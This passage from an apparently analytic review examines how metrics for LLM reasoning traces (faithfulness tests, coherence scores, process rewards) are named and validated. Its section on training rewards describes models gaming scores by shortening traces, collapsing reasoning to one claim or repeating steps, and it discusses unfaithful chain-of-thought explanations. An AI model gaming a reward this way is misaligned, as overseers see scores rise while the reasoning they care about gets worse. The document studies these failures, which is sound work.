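In a test set with 100 error-free responses and 25 for each of four error types, GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels only 57.8% of the time. A judge that never found an error would have matched about half the time. So Samineni and colleagues avoid one unsupported conclusion by choosing their names carefully, but their measurement of the improvement in coherence is still weak.

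### Do faithfulness tests measure faithfulness?

Readers can't tell from a trace alone whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, so researchers test faithfulness by changing the reasoning or the prompt and checking how the model responds. One test inserts a mistake into the reasoning. For example, a researcher might change 26 to 24 in a correct version of the pen trace and ask the model for its final answer. If the model still answers 26, its reasoning counts as unfaithful under this test, because the answer didn't depend on the written steps. Another test adds a hint to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is A", and checks whether the model follows the hint without mentioning it.

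Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such faithfulness tests measure *self-consistency*, meaning that a model's outputs fit together when its inputs change. (The ROSCOE score with that name compares the steps of a single trace.) A model could pass every test while producing its answer by one internal process and its explanation by another. The tests use only outputs, so they can't distinguish this model from one whose explanation describes how it reached its answer.

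On this account, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, so failing a test would be more informative than passing it. Even a failure can be misleading. When a researcher inserts a word into a question, the model may change its answer because the new word led it to give more weight to another part of the question. An explanation that omits the word could then be accurate. In the pen example, a model that answers 26 may have detected and corrected the mistake in the altered step.

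Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results differed widely. If the tests are all meant to measure a single property called faithfulness, this disagreement is a failure of convergent validity. It is less surprising if each test measures a different kind of inconsistency. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. This gets closer to the model's internal workings, but they say it has the same limit and describe it as a measure of self-consistency.

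A measure that Lanham and colleagues proposed in 2023 shows how the name can affect a conclusion. It asks a model each question twice, with and without written reasoning, and

unfaithfulness = share of questions with the same answer both times.

The premise is that if the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model didn't need the reasoning and may have written it after reaching the answer. Among models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, Lanham and colleagues found the lowest unfaithfulness at 13 billion. They concluded that only models of a certain capability "(but no higher)" seem to produce faithful reasoning on a given task. Taken at face value, this means anyone who needs faithful explanations should avoid the most capable models.

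Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment with three other families of models. They noticed that weak models often favor one letter in multiple-choice questions. A model that nearly always picks A will give the same answer with and without reasoning, regardless of what the reasoning is like. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options, measured how often the model still picked the same letter, and divided the unfaithfulness score by that share.

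Suppose a weak model gives the same answer with and without reasoning on 90% of questions, and picks the same letter after the options are shuffled on 90%. Its normalized score is 0.9/0.9, or 1. A strong model gives the same answer with and without reasoning on 80% of questions, but picks the same letter after shuffling on only 30%, because it follows the right option to its new letter. Its normalized score is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Since a higher score is read as less faithful reasoning, normalizing makes the strong model look much less faithful than the weak one, even though its raw score was lower.

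In the real data, accuracy explained only 2.5% of the variance in the original measure but 74% in the normalized one. The normalized score therefore largely measured how often a model gets the answer right. This makes sense because a model that can already solve a problem without written steps will usually give the same answer with them. Those steps can still be honest, like the working of a pupil who already knows that 7 × 8 is 56.

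The correlation with accuracy doesn't prove that the measure is wrong. Capable models may rely less on their written reasoning for easy questions, and the measure is a reasonable gauge of whether reasoning changes the answer. But Bentham and colleagues reject the inference from this to whether the reasoning is faithful, and they warn against using the measure to assess faithfulness at all. They also reject the idea that a more accurate model's reasoning is automatically less faithful.

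*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compares faithfulness metrics with human labels, using a benchmark in which annotators had marked traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. One standard metric removes each step in turn and measures how much the probability of the answer changes, on the theory that a faithful trace is one the answer depends on. The table shows how well three signals separated faithful from unfaithful traces among 633 of those in the benchmark. The results are converted to Somers' D, where positive values mean agreement with the annotators.

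| Signal | Somers' D |
|---|---|
| Step-removal metric | −0.30 |
| Whether the final answer is wrong | 0.39 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.54 |

The step-removal metric gave higher faithfulness scores to the traces annotators called unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can often work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a made-up justification may be closely tied to its answer. Answer correctness alone separated faithful from unfaithful traces at least as well as any purpose-built metric, because 69% of the unfaithful traces had wrong answers. Among traces with wrong answers, no metric did detectably better than chance, though the judge did.

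Like anyone who reads traces, these annotators may have based their labels partly on how plausible the reasoning seemed. But the step-removal result doesn't depend entirely on their labels. The metric was also inversely related to the labels on traces where the researchers had used a hint to change the model's answer, and those labels came from the experiment rather than from annotators.

Researchers still use self-consistency tests as faithfulness metrics despite these objections. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) edits a model's explanation so that it supports a different answer, then shows the edited explanation to the model in a new session. If the model switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. A model that follows any explanation it is given would do very well on this test. The test is more defensible under the paper's own definition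 of faithfulness, which includes consistency with the model's behavior. The paper also applies a second metric and labels the top quarter of explanations in each dataset faithful, so about a quarter receive that label regardless of their quality. The results can support claims about how explanations influence a model, but a report that 25% of explanations were faithful would only reflect the chosen cutoff.

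### How a length-sensitive score reverses a ranking

People often use metrics to decide which of two models reasons better. In this invented example, a "coherence" score passes a trace only if an NLI model finds no contradiction between any two steps. The NLI model catches every real contradiction, but it raises independent false alarms at the same 1% rate as in the earlier calculation for ROSCOE's Self-Consistency. Model B contradicts itself less often than model A, but writes longer traces.

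| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in each trace | 4 | 12 |
| Pairs of steps | 6 | 66 |
| Traces without a real contradiction | 90% | 96% |
| Chance of no false alarm | 0.99⁶ = 94.1% | 0.99⁶⁶ = 51.5% |
| Traces that pass | 84.7% | 49.5% |

Model A leads by 35 percentage points on a score called coherence, although its traces contain contradictions two and a half times as often. Because the error is systematic, testing more traces would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

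The score would still rank two models correctly if both wrote about four steps, and someone who wants short traces might be happy with model A anyway. But a report that "model A reasons more coherently" would be false, and readers couldn't detect the mistake from the final percentages.

In the first version of the RQEval paper, DeepSeek-V3 ranked second of seven models on accuracy and GPT-4o-mini ranked fifth. The two swapped places under weights meant for legal work, which put 60% of the total on consistency and coherence. The paper warned that anyone choosing by accuracy alone would unknowingly deploy the model with the least coherent and least consistent reasoning. In the corrected version, DeepSeek-V3 is second and GPT-4o-mini fifth under the legal weights too. The consistency score may not explain the whole reversal, because the researchers changed several things between versions, including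 how they extracted answers. But a law firm that followed the original legal ranking would have been choosing partly by how often a model repeats its own wording.

Different uses can still reasonably call for different weights. A lawyer may well accept slightly lower accuracy to get reasoning that doesn't contradict itself. The weights can reflect that preference only if the scores measure what the lawyer thinks they do.

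### What training on the score would reward

Using a metric as a training reward makes a naming error more serious, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. Suppose a developer rewards model B for passing the invented coherence test. If the model learned to avoid every real contradiction but still wrote 12 steps, its pass rate would rise from 49.5% to 51.5%. If it instead cut its traces to four steps and contradicted itself as often as before, its pass rate would rise to 90.4%. Shortening the traces would therefore raise the pass rate about 20 times as much as eliminating real contradictions, and a one-step answer would always pass.

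Training would therefore favor leaving out steps, which makes a trace less coherent by Lee and Hockenmaier's definition, while the developer would see the "coherence" score rise. Something similar happened when Kim and Yang used TRACE as the only reward and the model's reasoning shrank to a single claim.

Rewards can also push traces to be longer. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with several rewards. Their "process reward" is the share of a trace's steps whose calculations match the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than one and a half times as long as the reference. If the reference has four steps and the model writes four steps with one wrong, the reward is 3/4, or 0.75. If the model then repeats two of its correct calculations, and the program counts the repeats as matches, the reward rises to 5/6, or 0.83,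 even though the wrong step is still there. The six-step trace is still short enough to avoid the penalty.

The table shows results for the untrained model and three of the rewards. Accuracy covers all 1,319 test problems, and the other columns cover 45 of them. "Trace validity" is the share of traces without contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps.

| Reward | Accuracy | Trace validity | Difference in length from the reference, in steps | Share of matching steps |
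|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.1% | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 0.40 | 3.64 | 0.77 |
| Process reward only | 63.7% | 0.22 | 6.49 | 0.64 |
| 90% process, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.84 |

Training with the process reward alone produced the highest accuracy, but also the lowest trace validity and the longest traces. Palandye and colleagues observed that these traces sometimes repeated steps or digressed before returning to the right calculation. Yet in their abstract, they credit process-only training with "higher step validity" and lengths closer to the reference, the opposite of what the table shows. A reader who assumed that a process reward improves the process would have no reason to check the abstract against the table.

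Repeating correct steps can't be the whole explanation, because the share of matching steps also fell. Chance could also easily have affected the results, since they come from 45 problems and single training runs. The process reward increased a small model's right answers more than rewarding the answers themselves did. The mixed reward kept most of that gain, and the model trained with it produced traces about as valid as the untrained model's.

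## How can metrics be named, repaired and validated?

Many of these wrong conclusions began when researchers named a score after a quality before testing whether the score measured it. They can guard against this by naming the score after what the program computes, and using the quality's name only once there is evidence that the score measures that quality.

### Naming a score by its operation

The table rewrites three published names in this way.

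| Published name | Operational name | What can raise the score without better reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "Local logical coherence" (Şenol and colleagues) | Share of neighboring sentence pairs that an NLI model does not label contradictory | Answering in one sentence |
| "Stability" (Şenol and colleagues) | BERTScore similarity between repeated traces for the same question | Repeating a wrong answer in nearly the same words |
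| "Coherence" (Nandi and colleagues) | Share of similarity-weighted jumps that land on a neighboring step | Writing only two steps |

The new names are clumsy, but nobody would take them to mean that an argument holds together. They can also reveal differences that a word like "coherence" hides. Şenol and colleagues count the sentence pairs for which contradiction is the NLI model's most likely label. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports using their score unchanged, but describes it as 1 minus the average *probability* of contradiction. If the NLI model gives a pair a 45% chance of contradiction and a 50% chance of being neutral, the pair counts against the trace only if the program averages probabilities. One of the descriptions may just be loose, but "local logical coherence" fits both, so readers can't tell from the name which calculation was used.

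Explaining a name can work nearly as well as changing it. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* keeps the name "logical coherence" but tells readers that a reply without contradictions gets a 1 whether or not its conclusion is right. *Rigor in AI* (2025) calls for "terminological rigor", which means avoiding terms whose other meanings could mislead people about the construct. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that people who confuse a criterion with the metric for it may become unable to ask whether the metric is appropriate.

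An operational name still leaves some assumptions unstated. It should mention the NLI model, because the model may misjudge what counts as a contradiction, but the name doesn't explain how the program splits a trace into sentences. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) points out that even measuring a person's height involves decisions about shoes and hair.

### The evidence a quality name needs

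Jacobs and Wallach write about computer systems that affect people's lives, where a wrong name can cause serious harm. For example, US health systems use models to choose patients for programs that provide extra care. Many of these models were meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but they predicted the future cost of care. Even an accurate forecast of costs can be a bad measure of need, because Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs due to differences in their access to care. In one model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

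Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Besides convergent and discriminant validity, they ask whether scores look plausible, cover the whole construct, predict related things, support known hypotheses and have acceptable consequences. For a metric of reasoning traces, the most important evidence is:

1. a written definition of the quality
2. human ratings based on that definition
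3. a higher correlation with those ratings than with ratings of other dimensions
4. a correlation that remains when length and answer correctness are held constant
5. similar results on tasks and models that played no part in designing the metric

Evidence of this kind is often missing for benchmarks. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities. These percentages are approximate, because second reviewers checked a sample of 46 papers and their chance-corrected agreement with the first reviewers averaged 0.52. The articles came from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They were selected by a keyword search, then by GPT-4o mini, which removed clearly unsuitable papers, and finally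 by 29 experts who read the rest.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative test items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test items leaking into training data, use statistics, analyze errors, and justify construct validity. They apply these to GSM8K, whose developers attribute its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. They would measure how much each contributes. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but want people to be clearer when they interpret it as a test of logical reasoning.

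Their advice to state what a disputed term excludes applies directly to trace metrics. A definition of coherence could specify, for example, that wrong arithmetic doesn't make a trace incoherent. Jacobs and Wallach describe how the lack of a shared definition of fairness affected the debate over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Both sides' calculations were correct, but critics called the program unfair because its errors fell unequally on Black and white defendants, while its makers called it fair because a high score meant the same risk for both groups.

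Human ratings matter because agreement between two automatic scores can be misleading. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other programs that also count arrests as crimes.

*Filtered Reasoning Score* shows why dimensions need to be compared. Its LLM judge's scores for faithfulness, coherence and utility have rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another, and the paper describes them as a single "logical-quality axis". The factuality score is more distinct, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.61 with the other three. One name for faithfulness, coherence and utility would be more accurate until human ratings show that the judge can separate them.

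A *relabeling test* can suggest a better name. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For a benchmark they suspected of having the wrong label, they calculated

average correlation with benchmarks for the suspected concept − average correlation with benchmarks for the current one,

ignoring the signs of the correlations. BBQ, a test of social bias, has a question about Maria and John, who often go to the gym together. It asks who is strong, and the right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model could choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. For BBQ's accuracy score, the result was 0.15 in favor of reasoning over bias, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.23.

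One could test a "coherence" metric in the same way, by comparing it with several measures of coherence and several of step validity. But the test depends on those measures being named correctly, and it can mislead when metrics share a method. In the same data, whether two benchmarks both used an LLM judge predicted their correlation better than whether they measured the same concept. The test can also mislead if it ignores whether correlations are positive or negative. One fairness benchmark fitted better with knowledge benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, but its correlations with the knowledge benchmarks were negative, so "knowledge" would be a poor name for what it measures.

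Trace length shows why the fourth kind of evidence matters. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that output length alone could separate right from wrong answers with a Somers' D of 0.93 on one benchmark. A "coherence" score that only tracked length could therefore look excellent if researchers validated it against answer correctness. A fairer test would compare traces of similar length that all reach correct answers or all reach incorrect ones.

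Althoubi's results also show why a metric needs testing on new models. The Qwen3 models can run with or without written reasoning, using the same weights. In the 8-billion-parameter version, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on. A threshold chosen in one mode would have selected wrong answers in the other.

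### Exact checks

For some dimensions, a program can check the reasoning directly. It could extract "36 − 10 = 24" from the original pen trace, do the subtraction and mark the step wrong. It can run code that a model has written, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check every inference in a formal proof. These checks test almost exactly the quality being measured, so a name like "share of calculations that are correct" needs little further justification.

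A calculation can be correct but wrong for the problem. "36 + 10 = 46" would pass an arithmetic check, even though Maya gives pens away and the problem calls for subtraction. Code that passes its tests may fail on other inputs, and a formal proof may prove a slightly different statement from the one in the question. None of these checks shows that a trace explains enough for its reader.

Exact checks also depend on extracting the right text. In Althoubi's study, one model seemed to give 20 different answers on a benchmark with four answer options, until Althoubi excluded replies that the grader couldn't match to an option. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks that compare free-form answers with a label, because the model rankings on those benchmarks correlated at only 0.25 with those from an earlier study, compared with 0.74 for ten other benchmarks. They attribute the difference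 mainly to the format of the answers.

### AutoMetrics

For qualities that no program can check exactly, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, build a metric from a small amount of human feedback, such as thumbs up or down. A language model first writes 17 evaluators, most of them prompts that ask an LLM judge about one criterion. The program adds these to a bank of 48 existing metrics and picks the 30 that seem most relevant to the task. It then looks for the weighted sum of their scores that best matches the feedback:

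*w* = the weights, with a total length of 1, that maximize cov(*Xw*, *y*)²,

where *X* holds the standardized scores and *y* the human feedback. Finally, it keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, fits the weights again, and drops any newly written evaluator whose weight is negative.

Ryan and colleagues use two perturbation tests as evidence of construct validity:

sensitivity = share of texts that score lower after damage

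stability = 1 − average change in score after harmless edits

The metrics gave damaged texts a lower score in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the dataset. Using more than about 80 rated examples brought little improvement. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the metrics had a Kendall's tau of 0.15 to 0.38 with human feedback on five tasks and beat every alternative tested. With GPT-4o-mini, they did well on most tasks, but on travel plans their tau was −0.03, compared with 0.20 for a plain LLM judge.

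A poor metric can still do well on both sensitivity and stability. Suppose traces typically score 0.90, but 0.89 after damage and 0.80 after harmless rewording. Sensitivity is 100% and stability is 0.90, yet rewording changes the score ten times as much as damage does. The damage also lowers quality in general, so a score that falls whenever anything is wrong would pass no matter which dimension it was named after.

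A language model wrote the names of the criteria in the final metric. The weights show which criteria help predict a thumbs up, but not whether each criterion measures what its name suggests. None of the five tasks involved rating reasoning traces. Metrics built with one language model also performed worse when a different one ran them.

### Correcting an average with human ratings

Researchers can also keep people's ratings as the standard and use a metric only to make their estimates more precise. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, do this for comparisons between two systems. People rate both systems' outputs on a random sample of problems, and the metric scores the outputs on every problem. Their estimator can be written as

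estimated difference = *H* + λ(*A*ᵤ − *A*ᵣ).

*H* is the average difference between the systems' human ratings. *A*ᵣ is the average difference between their metric scores on the problems people rated, and *A*ᵤ is the same average on the unrated problems. The weight λ controls how much the metric can change the result.

Suppose models A and B each solve 1,000 problems, and people rate the coherence of both traces for 100 of them. Model A leads by 0.30 points in the ratings. The metric has A ahead by 0.50 on those 100 problems, but by only 0.40 on the other 900. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is

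0.30 + 0.6 × (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.24.

Judging by the metric, the rated problems seem to have favored model A by chance, so the estimate moves down a little. If the metric always exaggerated A's lead by the same amount, that error would cancel out because both *A*ᵤ and *A*ᵣ would include it.

The best weight depends on how closely the metric follows the ratings:

λ = cov(human difference, metric difference) / ((1 + rated/unrated) × variance of the metric difference).

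If the human differences have a standard deviation of 1.2, the metric differences have one of 0.9, and the two correlate at 0.5, the weight on the metric is 0.6. With 100 rated problems, the standard error falls from 0.12 to about 0.106, which would take 129 rated problems without the metric. When there are many more unrated problems than rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the ratings and one of 0.3 saves only 9%.

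Gao and colleagues compared this method with using a metric alone on six translation datasets. When they used only GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. With the correction, the figure was close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those from human ratings alone. But the usual significance test can give too many false positives in small samples, so Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead.

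The correction removes the metric's bias relative to the raters, but not the raters' own errors. If raters lower coherence ratings for bad arithmetic, the corrected average will also be too low. The method corrects only averages, so it can't show which individual traces are incoherent. Because the saving in ratings depends on the square of the correlation, a metric that ranks traces backward can save as many ratings as one that ranks them correctly. A score that correlates at −0.5 with coherence would save about 25% of the ratings, but "coherence" would be the wrong name for it.

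### Is it enough for a metric to be useful?

A developer could reply that a metric's name doesn't matter if the metric helps to catch wrong answers. *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (Xu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tests this use directly with a benchmark called R2PE. The benchmark has about 38,300 cases from eight datasets and several language models. Each case contains five traces for one question, and the task is to predict whether their most common answer is wrong.

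Counting how many of the five answers agree is a strong baseline. Xu and colleagues add a comparison of the traces themselves. For each sentence in one trace, an NLI model looks for the sentence in another trace that best supports it:

support = max(probability of entailment − probability of contradiction).

The score for a pair of traces is the support for the least supported sentence. The program averages these scores over all pairs, then averages the result with the agreement between the answers, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. In one case, four traces gave an actor's nationality as American and one correctly gave it as Canadian. The rescaled agreement was 0.6, but the traces contradicted one another enough to bring the combined score below 0, so the program correctly predicted that the answer was wrong.

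The combined score raised F1 for detecting wrong answers by an average of 5.1 points over counting answers alone. This gain is good evidence for using the score as a warning but poor evidence for calling it a measure of consistency or sound reasoning, as its false alarms show. In one set of GPT-4 answers, the combined score caught 68 wrong answers that counting missed, but also raised 53 false alarms that counting avoided. The traces really did conflict in only 14 of these 53. In 18 the NLI model made a mistake, in 14 some traces contained extra information, and in 7 the traces reached the right answer by different routes.

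Jacobs and Wallach include prediction among their seven aspects of construct validity, but say it mainly concerns how useful a measurement is, not what it means. A developer who uses the R2PE score to send doubtful answers to a person only needs to know how often the score is right. Someone using it to decide what to fix in a model needs to know what a low score means, so a wrong name makes it less useful for that purpose.

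A metric's usefulness also needs to be tested directly, because a metric can correlate strongly with correct answers without improving results. Althoubi weighted votes by each answer's confidence and tested 280 combinations of method, dataset and model. None beat an ordinary majority vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and ordinary votes agreed 98.5% of the time, so even a signal that predicted correctness well could rarely change the result.

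### How many ratings would it take?

Developers may also object that human ratings cost too much. Suppose a "coherence" metric correlates at 0.5 with coherence ratings and at 0.3 with validity ratings, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.5 with each other. The table gives the approximate number of traces people must rate to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the first correlation is higher than the second. All rows but the last use the Williams test.

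| Situation | Traces needed |
|---|---|
| The case above | 150 |
| The two ratings correlate at 0.7 instead of 0.5 | 90 |
| The metric's correlations are 0.5 and 0.4 | 580 |
| 0.5 and 0.3 are the correlations without noise, but the ratings have a reliability of 0.5 | 520 |
| People rate different traces for each dimension | 280 for each dimension |

One person could rate the 150 or so traces needed in a little over six hours, if they are similar to the traces used to test ROSCOE, which took annotators about two and a half minutes each. Repeating the study on three more tasks would bring the total to about 25 hours. Longer or harder traces would take more time, and noisy ratings can more than triple the number needed, so writing clear instructions for raters may save more work than it takes. AutoMetrics can build a metric from 80 examples, but a study of that size would have only a slightly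 better than even chance of detecting the difference.

A small team working on long proofs or medical cases may not be able to afford this. It can still publish the score under its operational name and release the traces so that others can rate them.
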